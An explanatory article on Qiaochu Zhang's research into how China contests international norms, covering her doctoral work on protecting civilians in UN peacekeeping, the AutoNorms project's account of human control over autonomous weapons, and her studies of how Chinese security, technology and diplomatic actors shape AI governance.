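# Qiaochu Zhang: career and research on China and military AI norms, including the AutoNorms project

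## Zhang's career and doctoral research on China and the protection of civilians

Qiaochu Zhang is an international relations scholar who studies how China influences international norms, which are shared standards of appropriate behaviour, mostly among states. Her doctoral research was on the protection of civilians in United Nations peacekeeping. Her later work is on artificial intelligence (AI), including its military uses. Some of it is part of AutoNorms, a European research project on how weapons with autonomous functions change norms on the use of force.

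Norms matter for military AI partly because there is little law on the subject. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, one of AutoNorms' main findings is that where states have not agreed legal norms, norms still emerge from how they design weapons, train people on them and operate them, usually out of public view. What China's armed forces and officials come to treat as normal could therefore matter a good deal. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) call Chinese views on the ethics of AI in war increasingly consequential for global security but underexamined, and offer what they describe as the first systematic mapping of the debate inside China. Zhang and others who took up the question earlier had no such mapping to draw on.

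### Education and posts

Zhang earned a BA in International Politics at Fudan University in China and an MA in International Relations at King's College London. She completed a PhD in Politics at the University of Manchester in 2024, according to the European University Institute. James Pattison supervised her doctorate. When announcing the article that came out of it, Zhang (2025) also thanked Jess Gifkins and Laura McLeod for their guidance. While in Manchester, she helped convene a workshop for early-career researchers at the university's China institute.

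Zhang earned a doctorate at the University of Manchester and held a postdoctoral position on the AutoNorms project at the Center for War Studies, University of Southern Denmark, in Odense. Ingvild Bode, a professor there, led the project with funding from the European Research Council. According to the university's *Ingvild Bode* page, it ran from August 2020 to July 2025.

In early 2023, the University of Southern Denmark published a job advertisement titled *Postdoctoral fellow in the ERC Starting project AUTONORMS*. It names no appointee, so it is evidence about the position, not about Zhang's own terms. The fellow was to study Chinese practices relating to autonomous weapon systems (weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention) and publish at least two journal articles and two blog pieces. Applicants needed a doctorate, good Mandarin and a thesis related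 to international security, China or constructivist international relations, which studies how shared ideas shape what states do. Knowledge of AI was "desirable" but not required, so someone who had written on China and peacekeeping could qualify without having worked on weapons technology.

In Denmark, Zhang continued to address the protection of civilians. In spring 2025 she appeared on the podcast WarPod, in an episode recorded around a Copenhagen conference on the future of human protection, a broad term for efforts to shield populations from violence and atrocity.

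By early August 2025 Zhang had left Odense for the European University Institute in Florence, where she became a postdoctoral Max Weber Fellow at the Florence School of Transnational Governance. Continuing her work on AI, she is studying how the practices and interactions of domestic actors make up China's approach to AI governance, how others perceive that approach regionally and internationally, and what it means for international order. She also runs the social media accounts of the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, an International Studies Association journal that Pattison co-edits.

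Zhang's institute biography says her work has appeared or is forthcoming in outlets including *International Peacekeeping*, *International Affairs* and *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations*. *International Peacekeeping* published the article from her doctorate. The biography gives no titles for her work in the other two. Two articles on AI governance in China followed in 2025. The first, published in July, is about think tanks. *Different fields, different appropriateness?* (Zhang, 2025), published in November, is about how a state first arrives at a position.

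### The doctoral article and the norm it examines

The article from Zhang's doctorate, "Norm Complexity and Contestation: Navigating China's Approaches to the Protection of Civilians", was published in March 2025. Zhang presented it as PhD work on China's contestation of the principle of protecting civilians. Norm contestation is dispute over what a norm means, whether it is valid or how it should be applied. A government can contest a norm without rejecting it, either in a Security Council speech or through what its officials and soldiers do. For example, a government that supports protecting civilians only where the host state agrees is contesting the norm's application.

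Zhang starts from the premise that the protection of civilians is already a relatively highly institutionalised international norm, since it is a core mandate in most UN peacekeeping operations. The Security Council has written it into one mission after another for a quarter of a century. That makes it awkward for states to reject the norm outright, so one would expect them to disagree about its details.

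The word "most" needs explaining, since only five of the UN's eleven missions in 2026 have an explicit mandate to protect civilians. The mission in Sierra Leone in 1999 was the first to have such a mandate, according to *Protection of Civilians (PoC)*, a briefing from ZIF, Germany's centre for international peace operations. The six current missions without one, including the force in Cyprus and the observers in Kashmir, all began before the Sierra Leone mission, so the mandate is close to standard for missions the Council has set up since.

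In many cases the Security Council authorises peacekeepers to use all necessary means, up to deadly force, to prevent or respond to threats of physical violence against civilians. According to UN Peacekeeping, they must act within their capabilities and areas of operation, and without prejudice to the host government's responsibility. The last condition causes the most trouble, because it is easy to honour when rebels attack a village and the army is far away but very hard when the army is the attacker.

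Protecting civilians also involves more than force, and it falls to a mission's civilian and police staff as well as its soldiers. The UN divides the work into three tiers: dialogue and engagement, physical protection, and building a protective environment. Physical protection can mean sheltering people as well as fighting for them. In August 2025, the mission in South Sudan was protecting around 37,000 people at a site inside its base in Malakal, according to ZIF. The UN's *2023 protection of civilians policy* (2023) adds that the mandate often overlaps with others, including support for peace processes, human rights, the rule of law, child protection and action against sexual violence in conflict.

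The protection of civilians is a complex norm by the UN's own description, however theorists define "complex". It covers several activities, each related to other norms that have their own supporters and opponents. A government might pay for a mission's patrols, object to its human rights reporting and say nothing about its mediation. All three are positions on the protection of civilians, and a simple count of states for and against it would miss these differences.

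The bundling may even have helped the norm to survive. According to an analysis published by the Global Observatory, a peace and security site, the norm has lasted because it is divided into three tiers, as members disagree deeply about whether peacekeepers should use force proactively. The division has also left mandates unclear. A norm can be highly institutionalised while states still disagree about much of it. The UN's Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations, in which states debate peacekeeping policy, first mentioned the protection of civilians in a report in 2009, ten years after Sierra Leone. Even then, states on the committee said that they were recognising what the Security Council had mandated and had not reached a consensus of their own.

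### What China accepts and what it disputes

Other research on China's place in that argument gives context for Zhang's findings. The International Peace Institute's *The Future of the Protection of Civilians in UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2021) distinguishes the norms of a liberal order based on human rights from the tools used to project force, mostly through non-Western peacekeepers. According to the report, Britain, France and the United States have tended to treat the norms and tools as one, while China has mildly opposed the norms and taken a growing but cautious interest in the tools.

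Peter and Wang (2024), in *China's Approach to Human Security within and outside UN Peacekeeping*, point out that China has been the most visible objector to the concept of human security, which puts the safety of people rather than states at the centre. Yet it has also sent more troops than any other permanent member of the Security Council to missions with a mandate to protect civilians. To make sense of this combination, Peter and Wang divide what outsiders can do into mediation, physical protection (including the use of force) and capacity building. The division helps because a state can be keen on mediation and capacity building while keeping its distance from physical protection. Troop numbers show that a government is willing to take part in a mission, but not that it shares other governments' reasons for the mission or that its soldiers would open fire to protect a civilian.

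The Libyan crisis of 2011 illustrates this partial acceptance. China could have vetoed Security Council Resolution 1973, which authorised international intervention, but it abstained. Commentators commonly connect the case with the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that other states should act through the UN when a government manifestly fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Shesterinina (2016) argues that this principle did not play a major role in China's decision, since China regarded it as merely a concept that could not serve as a basis for intervention. China had, however, endorsed the protection of civilians in armed conflict, and Shesterinina finds that this norm explains the abstention better. If this is right, China accepted one norm about protecting people but declined another that many Western governments saw as naturally going with it.

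A second account, the European Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Beijing's official perspectives on R2P*, puts more weight on consent. According to this account, China associates the coercive part of the Responsibility to Protect with military intervention against a government's will. It has responded by adding the condition that the state concerned, or failing that a regional organisation, should agree to whatever the Council proposes. This condition makes the Responsibility to Protect, as China depicts it, look much more like the protection of civilians.

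The Libyan vote doesn't show which of these two explanations is correct, because regional consent and the endorsed norm were both present. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, and China referred to the League's position when it explained its abstention. An abstention is also weak evidence of support, because governments have many reasons for not blocking a proposal.

The Libyan case is also hard to apply to peacekeeping. The intervention in Libya was an air campaign against a sitting government, whereas a UN peacekeeping mission normally deploys with the host government's consent, which is the condition China cares about. This may be a large part of why China can object to intervention in one country and send a battalion to another without seeing a contradiction. The disagreement would then return during the mission if the host government wanted peacekeepers to stand aside. Barelli's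 *China and Peacekeeping* (2022) describes China's position on consent, impartiality and the use of force as ambivalent.

*China as a norm shaper* (2024), a paper listed for a June 2024 conference of the British International Studies Association, compares China's approach to three norms: the protection of civilians, the Responsibility to Protect and liberal development assistance. The conference programme does not name a speaker for it. The paper uses interviews with elites and official documents in English and Chinese. It reports that the intensity and type of contestation varied across the three norms. China's readiness to promote its own norms also varied, as did its choice between working inside established institutions and going outside them. The proposed explanations concern the norm itself, the space in which the dispute takes place and the agency of those involved.

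China responded differently to the three norms, which suggests that it doesn't simply dislike liberal norms. Findings from a study of a single norm, such as Zhang's on the protection of civilians, therefore can't be applied to other norms, including those on AI, without checking.

Much of this evidence consists of votes, speeches and documents. Bode and Karlsrud (2018), in *Implementation in practice*, instead studied how the same norm was implemented. Mandates allowed peacekeepers to use force to protect civilians, but a 2014 UN report had found that missions routinely avoided doing so. Their explanation starts with the norm's ambiguity. Member states had different ideas of what protecting civilians involved, and these differences affected implementation, including the everyday work of the military advisers whom governments post to UN headquarters in New York. On this view, a norm's meaning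 depends partly on what practitioners do with it, so a government's official endorsement does not fully settle that meaning. In 2020 Bode began AutoNorms, which applies a related approach to weapons.

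## The AutoNorms project and its earlier work on China

AutoNorms is short for "Transforming Norms Research through Practices: Weaponised Artificial Intelligence, Norms, and Order". The European Research Council funded it through a Starting Grant of €1,499,759, according to *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), an article for the council's website. Bode earned a doctorate at Tübingen in 2013, worked at the United Nations University in Tokyo and lectured at the University of Kent before moving to Denmark with the grant. The project had published its main theoretical claims and its first study of China by 2023, two years before Zhang's articles on AI governance.

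### The design of the project

In *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, her outline of the project, Bode objected that researchers usually studied norms from the top down, as if only institutionalised legal norms shaped what states do. AutoNorms would work from the bottom up, starting with practices, which are patterned ways of doing things in a social setting. Examples include giving a speech at the UN, testing a missile and drilling a crew, though nobody may ever state the assumptions behind the drill.

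The project looked for practices in four settings. The military setting covers how armed forces develop and use weapons, where Bode expected to find conflicting pressures. Autonomy offers speed and stealth, but it conflicts with older ideas of courage and honour in war, and the United States has cancelled several programmes out of reluctance to let machines decide to kill. The transnational political setting is mainly the UN debate, including the campaigners who take part.

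The dual-use setting covers civilian technology with military applications, such as self-driving cars. Bode doubted that progress in civilian technology would carry over easily to military use, because a motorway is far more orderly than a city under attack. The fourth setting, popular imagination, covers films, fiction and press images. Western stories often show robots turning on their owners, whereas Japan is known for a warmer attitude to robots. Bode left open whether such attitudes affect what people think of robotic weapons.

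The team compared these settings in China, Japan, Russia and the United States, which Bode chose because they had invested most in military AI or had the most advanced AI and robotics industries. The team later added France and India. From the start, China stood out as the only country that was developing AI weapons but might support a legal ban on fully autonomous ones.

*The role of AI in warfare*, the official project description on CORDIS, reports that more than 130 systems already in use can track targets autonomously. A system that tracks targets does not necessarily choose and attack them, so the figure shows how common automation is in weapons, not how many autonomous weapon systems exist.

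### How a practice becomes a norm

The argument starts with design. Engineers who give a weapon autonomous features use a target profile, such as a weight, a sound or a radar signature, to define what it will treat as a target. A broad profile misses fewer real targets but also includes things that nobody meant to hit. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) regard the choice of profile as a value judgement that developers might neither disclose nor think hard about. Designers also make assumptions about the weapon's operators, such as how far they will trust its output and when they will be able to step in.

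Armed forces then train crews to work within those design choices. As crews do this repeatedly, the amount of control the design leaves to people comes to seem normal, and then appropriate. According to the project, this understanding now works as a norm because it guides how states build and use the next weapon, even though no treaty contains it. Militaries began automating parts of targeting during the Second World War, but states have debated autonomous weapons at the UN only since 2014.

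The project developed its air defence example most fully. A typical system detects an incoming object, classifies it and presents it to the operator as a target to attack. The operator has to approve or reject the attack. In some systems the operator picks from a list of suggested targets, or can only veto an attack, and only for a short time. Bode told Ruigrok that operators sometimes have as little as ten seconds, hardly enough to check independently whether the target is a proper one.

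Bode and colleagues take three conditions for human control from research on how people work with machines. Operators must have a working understanding of how the system reaches its decisions, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's output. They conclude, drawing on earlier studies of air defence by Bode and Tom Watts, that operators do not meet these conditions. Operators now have almost no part in the decision, yet their job has become harder because they are supervising a more complex machine.

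According to CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the project's report for the period to January 2025, some states ignored these older systems in the UN debate. Others said that air defence and similar systems were a separate matter because they had human operators, and still others praised existing practice as the best available. The United States offered its Phalanx and Aegis air defence systems as models of appropriate human-machine interaction. None of these responses leads anyone to ask how much control the operators really have.

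The project concludes that a norm of human control has emerged but that it requires very little control. The norm gives people a reduced role in particular decisions to use force and treats that role as appropriate. A state can therefore truthfully report that a human approves every attack and still fall well short of what most people would understand by control.

In Ruigrok's April 2026 article, Bode said the operator had become "a passive supervisor rather than an active controller". She thinks much of the remedy lies in the design stage, because there are limits to what anyone can change once a system is in service. She also fears that accepting less human control in war will make it easier to accept in policing or welfare. The air defence studies can't support that last point, because they concern only weapons.

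### Habit, necessity and secrecy

A sceptic could accept everything above about air defence and still deny that there is a norm, because people do many things repeatedly without thinking them right. Operators have ten seconds because the missile would hit if they took longer, and a navy may see this limit as an unfortunate necessity. The project's wording adds to the problem by describing states as designing and using these weapons "according to understandings of appropriateness". If such understandings are part of what makes something a practice, then every practice involves a norm by definition and none could be mere habit.

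Bode replies that norms are often implicit, and that not everyone has to share them. Slavery was once a norm because people treated it as normal and appropriate, however wrong it was. An understanding counts as a norm if it influences how states and militaries design and use technology. This explains why a norm can exist without a text or general approval, but it doesn't tell us how to distinguish norms from habits, which can also influence design.

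The project's evidence about the UN debate offers a better answer. When American diplomats cite Phalanx and Aegis as examples of appropriate control, they are using an existing practice as a standard for others. People don't usually do that with a mere habit, so this is good evidence of a norm. The evidence is weaker for states that kept quiet about their older systems, since silence could mean approval, indifference or a wish to avoid questions. Even in the American case, the order of events is uncertain. Decades of practice may have shaped what officials thought appropriate, or officials may have wanted to keep the weapons and looked for a justification afterwards. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a military could easily have given operators more control but declined because it thought they had enough.

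Secrecy is the other obvious problem. Bode planned to uncover practices that official texts don't reveal by combining a database of weapons, interviews, observation of meetings, analysis of images and surveys of public attitudes. According to Ruigrok, the team ended up sitting in on UN meetings and talking to diplomats informally, which over time won them invitations to closed expert meetings where officials and company representatives spoke more freely. They also read manufacturers' brochures, press releases and interviews, and compared military systems with similar civilian products, whose makers publish more. Accidents in which air defence crews fired on their own side helped too, because more people then spoke up and more reports appeared on how the systems worked.

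These are sensible ways around the problem, but they give indirect evidence. A brochure describes what a weapon can do, perhaps with exaggeration, but not how a crew uses it under fire. Bode and colleagues open their article with an example. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The head of the manufacturer replied that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. Outsiders have found it hard to establish which mode the drones were in, so nobody can say with confidence what the practice was or what norm it supports.

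The difficulty is greatest for China and Russia, where Bode says researchers could not observe military exercises directly. Researchers can also learn from accidents only if those accidents become public. The project's account of how norms form in practice is therefore better supported for air defence in general than for the Chinese military in particular.

### Why China supports a ban but defines it narrowly

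Guangyu Qiao-Franco, then a postdoctoral researcher in Odense, wrote the project's main early study of China, *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023), with Bode. They ask why China repeatedly supports a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons but understands the term so narrowly that the ban would leave out the uses of AI China considers beneficial.

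A 2018 Chinese position paper sets five requirements for a weapon to count as autonomous. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill and maim regardless of conditions or targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that extend its abilities beyond what people expected.

Very few weapons would meet all five conditions. The definition would exclude a drone that chose its own targets but had a working abort signal, or one that could distinguish a tank from a bus. It would even exclude an ordinary landmine, which arguably meets the first four conditions but cannot learn. China would lose almost nothing by giving up weapons that did qualify, since it is hard to see why any army would want a weapon it could not stop or direct at the enemy, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons.

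Qiao-Franco and Bode attribute China's ambivalent position at the UN to competing practices within the country in four areas: the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. The practices in each area produce their own normativity, meaning an understanding of what is appropriate that may still be forming and need not be widely shared. These understandings of human control and machine autonomy conflict.

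The comparison that both researchers wrote with Huelss and two other colleagues covers China's plans, weapons and diplomacy. China's economic and technology plans, including the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, call for leadership in AI. Its 2019 defence white paper looks ahead to "intelligentised" warfare, and its arms makers offer munitions that circle over an area before striking (loitering munitions) and can reportedly find targets on their own. Chinese guidelines on civilian AI, however, call for keeping applications under human control. At the UN, Chinese diplomats have proposed a treaty modelled on the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons and argued that national reviews of new weapons are not enough.

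For China, this comparison relies on diplomatic papers, policy documents, published descriptions of weapons and the researchers' observations at UN meetings, where the Chinese delegation showed no clear urgency about a treaty. These sources can show that different parts of the Chinese state and industry talk about AI in different ways, but they are less useful for explaining how those differences produced the official position, because no outsiders were present when officials settled it. Bode and colleagues found little information on whether the Chinese military was working on any prohibitions of its own.

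Another, simpler explanation is that China may want a ban that restrains the United States but leaves its own programmes alone. Bode and colleagues' own findings give this considerable support. They find that China worries mainly about geopolitics, in particular that more advanced states will use autonomous weapons to start wars or "pursue hegemony", and that many Chinese analysts see the United States as the front-runner. A unified government with that worry could have written the 2018 definition.

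The two explanations are compatible, since a government can be divided at home and calculating abroad, but they imply different patterns. If competing domestic practices matter most, China's position should shift as one group gains influence relative to another. If rivalry matters most, it should change with the country's relations with Washington. Bode's remarks to Ruigrok lean towards rivalry, as she says that China sought more room for manoeuvre as its dynamics with the United States evolved. But she also wants to know whether China's regulation of civilian AI will affect military systems, which would be a domestic influence. She and her colleagues had left that question open three years earlier.

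### China's position at the UN in 2026

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), China kept its five conditions through the 2025 sessions. In a 2022 paper, it had proposed banning "unacceptable" systems, defined as those that meet all five conditions, and regulating the rest to ensure "appropriate" human involvement. China supports a binding treaty, but only after states agree on definitions and scope. It abstained in November 2025 when 156 states at the General Assembly backed a resolution urging work towards a treaty.

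Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, used similar language in October 2026, telling a General Assembly committee that weapons "must remain under human control", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). Sun listed four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. "Differentiated regulation" presumably continues the two-tier idea. On 29 October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, and nine abstained. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five that voted against as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China was not among them, but this alone doesn't show that it supported the resolution.

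The convention's review conference in Geneva the following month ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the text weakening hour by hour through the last night, until Russia had got both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" removed. Løvold, who writes for an organisation that campaigns on international law, blames Russia and the United States, not China.

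Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting, lists China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol to the convention. This category is loose, since it also includes European and NATO states, yet the same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among those resisting a binding law. China could also support a protocol and still insist on its five conditions when states decided what the protocol would prohibit. Because Russia refused any negotiations, the conference never reached the point where China would have had to say which of its own weapons it would give up.

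## Zhang's studies of how China forms its position on AI governance

In *Different fields, different appropriateness?*, Zhang asks how a state forms its stance on AI governance before taking that stance abroad. AutoNorms funded the work, which appeared in the journal *Cooperation and Conflict*.

Outsiders mostly see China's final position on AI governance. In July 2025, for instance, Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026). A foreign listener could not have told whether Chinese officials, soldiers and engineers had disagreed about any of it beforehand.

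Zhang argues that people in China differ over how to govern AI, and that their differences affect the position China takes. In her abstract, on which this paragraph is based, she distinguishes the fields of security, technology and diplomacy. Each has its own normativity, or understanding of what is appropriate, and various actors compete to influence the state's overall approach.

### What a field is

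The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used "field" for an arena in which actors compete over particular stakes from unequal positions. In universities, one of his examples, scholars compete for recognition from other scholars, and a private fortune helps them much less than it would in business. Bourdieu called the resources that count in a field "capital". Those with the most capital usually have the most say over the rules, including what counts as good work, and newcomers have to accept those rules or try to change them. People who have spent long enough in a field stop noticing many of its rules.

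This idea fills a gap in the AutoNorms theory, which may explain how repetition makes a practice seem appropriate, but not whose practice prevails when armies, companies and ministries all repeat different things. Zhang attributes differences in understandings between fields to the issues at stake and to the dominant actors whose practices produce those understandings. Hierarchy and power therefore matter in her account, and the understanding that prevails need not be the one most people in the field would have chosen.

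The two reasons are hard to separate because stakes and actors usually change together. Soldiers tend to dominate arenas concerned with war, while companies tend to dominate those concerned with products. One way to separate them would be to find a technology that officials began to treat as a security matter while the same companies kept making it. If those companies then changed their views on how to govern it, the stakes must have had some effect of their own.

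The boundaries between fields are also hard to draw. Zhang calls the fields intersecting but distinct, and in China the overlap between security and technology is large. Zeng (2025) points out in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* that the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 made military-civilian integration one of its six key tasks. A company that sells image recognition to both hospitals and the army belongs to two fields. Qiao-Franco and Bode, writing about weapons, had divided the fields differently and treated the economy as a separate area. Either division may be useful, but a finding about differences between fields is more convincing if it doesn't depend on how the researcher divides them.

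### China as a least-likely case

Zhang uses China as a "least-likely" case, one in which a theory has the smallest chance of being right, because most people would expect a one-party state with a powerful leader to set policy at the top and have everyone else repeat it. If competing understandings appear even there, they should be at least as common in countries where ministries, companies and campaigners can argue in public. A single case can then support a more general claim than it normally could.

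How much support this gives depends on how surprising the result is. It would not greatly surprise the many China specialists who, since the 1980s, have described policymaking there as bargaining among ministries, provinces and state companies, a view known as "fragmented authoritarianism". Recent research on AI has also found many participants. In *State, society, and market*, Chen and Xu (2025) studied the protection of minors and content regulation, and rejected the picture of a monolithic, state-driven model because companies and society also play a part. In *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, Zhu (2026) counts six main groups of stakeholders, whose interests converge in some situations and conflict in others.

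Such work makes Zhang's conclusion more believable and less surprising. But Chen and Xu's cases are civilian, and the government has practical reasons to listen to companies about civilian technology, because the companies know how it works and have to carry out the rules. The Party has the most reason to control decisions about security tightly, so evidence of competing understandings there would count for more than evidence from a civilian field such as video games.

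A least-likely case can show that a process occurs where it seemed unlikely without showing that the process is the main influence on the result. China's leaders could let three fields develop different views, hear them all, and then do what they had already intended to do.

### Human control in the three fields

In the paper's abstract, Zhang does not name the dominant actors in each field, say what each considers appropriate, or describe her sources and method. Chinese statements on human control, which comes up in all three fields, give some idea of what there is to explain. These statements come from other sources, not from her findings.

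Chinese delegates to the UN weapons talks have repeatedly said that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to comply with the laws of war. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, explains that this requires people to keep enough oversight, judgement and accountability over critical functions, especially choosing and attacking targets. In these talks, human control is a legal standard, and the stakes include China's reputation and its freedom to build weapons that fall outside its own narrow definition.

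In public, China's defence and foreign ministries say much the same thing about human control of weapons. On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry said nearly the same at the UN seven months later.

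Jiang was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) reports that Jiang warned that letting AI "affect war decisions" could undermine ethical restraints and accountability, and mentioned *The Terminator*. Yet China's 2017 plan, which Zeng quotes, aimed to use AI to support "military command and decision-making". These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because software can advise a commander without taking over the decision. But advice that never affected a decision would be useless, so Jiang's objection, taken literally, would apply to Chinese plans too.

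On the technology side, much of the work is pledges, principles and standards. An alliance of Chinese universities and companies published a pledge of self-discipline in May 2019, and an expert group set up by the science ministry followed in June with eight principles for responsible AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019). In a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Zhu writes that companies lead the development of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the state, which first initiates the work, then supports it and finally supervises it. A company that helps write a standard for human oversight also has to sell products that meet it, so it will think about cost and reliability in a way that a diplomat need not.

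People in all three fields can thus endorse human control but mean different things by it. A delegate in Geneva may want wording that other states will accept, a commander may want a weapon that obeys, and an engineer may want a testable requirement. If Zhang found differences like these, they would tend not to show in official statements, because everyone uses the same term.

Zhang introduces two mechanisms to explain how these understandings become one position, though she does not name them in the abstract. If, for example, the strongest field overrides the others whenever they clash, foreign governments would need to persuade only that field. If each field instead gets its way on its own subjects, the national position could contain commitments that don't fit together well, such as China's support for a ban that it defines so narrowly. Both possibilities are compatible with the finding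 that three fields have three understandings, but neither is necessarily one of Zhang's mechanisms.

Zhang also presents the study as useful to those who hope to work with China on global frameworks for AI, though the abstract again doesn't include her advice. One fairly clear implication is that foreign diplomats would benefit from contact with people outside Chinese diplomacy. They normally deal with Chinese diplomats, who on her account come from only one of the fields that shape China's position. The two sides may therefore agree on a text whose key terms mean something else to the people in China who buy weapons or write software. Some Chinese institutions exist partly to provide contact with these people.

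### Think tanks as go-betweens

Zhang's *Navigating the In‐Between Space* (2025), a short article in *Global Policy*, is about two of these institutions: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The description here is based on the article's abstract.

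For this study Zhang used the idea of a community of practice, a group of people who learn and share a way of working through regular contact. Photocopier technicians who swap stories about difficult repairs are a well-known example. Such groups develop habits and a vocabulary that outsiders find hard to follow, so someone who belongs to two of them can be valuable to both. Zhang calls CAICT and CISS "boundary brokers" because they connect Chinese communities in government, the private sector and academia with one another, and in some cases with communities abroad. She finds that they use this position to influence AI governance.

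She also finds that the two differ in subtle ways because they are different types of organisation and have different relationships with the government. The abstract gives no examples, but their public work suggests what these differences might be. CAICT, a ministry's own institute, led the alliance of companies and universities behind the 2019 pledge, as *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* records. CISS is more visible in exchanges with foreigners. In November 2025 its website carried *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, in which Xiao (2025) replied to another researcher, Sisson, who had proposed an order of priority for what to govern and what the United States and China might agree on first. Xiao praised the proposal and accepted that the two countries have a special responsibility to prevent military AI from harming civilians, but doubted that genuine dialogue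 was easy amid their rivalry.

An exchange like this shows contact but does not establish influence. To show that a think tank shaped policy, a researcher would want to trace a phrase or idea from a meeting it organised to a regulation or diplomatic paper, and to rule out that the ministry already favoured it. This is always difficult, but especially when the think tank belongs to the ministry, as CAICT does, because the ministry may be using it to test or spread a view that officials already hold.

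Zhang presents the article partly as a study of whether the community-of-practice approach works in an authoritarian country. This is uncertain because the approach stresses learning through regular contact, and a broker that depends on the government may find it much easier to carry messages from officials to companies than from companies to officials. Both would count as bridging, but the government would learn only from the companies' messages.

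Zhu's work on standards raises a different problem because it places the state and companies within a single community of practice, whereas Zhang treats government and the private sector as separate communities that need someone to connect them. They may both be right about different activities. Engineers from ministries and companies who meet every month to draft a technical standard could well form one community, while the officials who write national AI policy and the executives who have to follow it remain in separate ones. But the disagreement about where the gaps are still matters, because the importance of brokers depends on how wide those gaps are.

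Zhang's two articles also give different impressions of Chinese policymaking. The field study describes a struggle for position that those with more power tend to win, while the think-tank study describes a community of practice whose members learn from one another. CAICT could be both a helpful translator between companies and officials and an ambitious institute that gains standing by making itself indispensable to them. The think-tank study is more likely to show the first role and the field study the second, so neither gives a full picture of CAICT.

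### Shared principles and the American example

Zhang emphasises differences, while Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson found much in common. They drew on official, military and academic sources to identify three principles that define the Chinese debate on the ethics of military AI. Chinese participants reject a single universal ethics in favour of frameworks based on state sovereignty, insist on human control under the Party's leadership, and use ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security.

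The second principle gives human control a political purpose. The People's Liberation Army is the armed wing of the Communist Party, so a weapon that ignored its commander would be a political problem as well as a danger to civilians. A Chinese general and a humanitarian lawyer could therefore both sincerely demand human control but expect different things from it. The general might be satisfied with a weapon that always followed orders, while the lawyer would also want to know what the orders were and whether the person giving them understood the situation.

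Zhang's account is compatible with shared principles, because people can accept a principle and still disagree about what it requires. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson also find that Chinese actors actively debate military AI governance. Their results suggest that the disagreements have limits, though, since the same principles appear in sources from the army, the government and universities. The comparison is weakest for Zhang's technology field, because Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson studied military ethics, and a company mainly concerned with licensing a chatbot would have little reason to join that debate.

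Zeng's study adds an influence from outside China. He collected every article in China's largest academic database whose title contained the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". This gave him 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, with more than 800,000 characters. The writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, most of whom worked for military institutes, universities or companies. Ninety of the 140 mention the United States, and the articles name it more often than all other countries put together.

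The first article, from 1988, described American work on AI systems to support military decisions and urged China to start studying them. Little followed until about 2015. Interest then grew with the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, which many Chinese strategists read as a plan to use AI to preserve America's military lead, and with the victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol. The most cited of the 140 articles is about how AlphaGo worked and what it might mean for war. The White House published two AI strategy papers in 2016, and China's national plan followed in July 2017. Zeng believes China was emulating the American approach. The timing and the similarities between the documents support this, though he notes that some Chinese AI initiatives were older.

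Most of the writers admired American progress, thought that China was behind, and wanted it to catch up. This contrasts with the common American fear that China had already won. Only a few urged caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces.

This agreement among officers, engineers and company staff crosses the line between security and technology, but it is less awkward for Zhang than it first looks, because Zeng's selection method makes agreement likely. He acknowledges that people who write articles with "intelligent" and "military" in the title mostly believe in the subject. Many of them also belong to the security field through their affiliations. He also warns that public articles do not represent the Chinese military's official stance. His evidence is therefore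 more useful for studying how one field thinks about military AI than for comparing fields.

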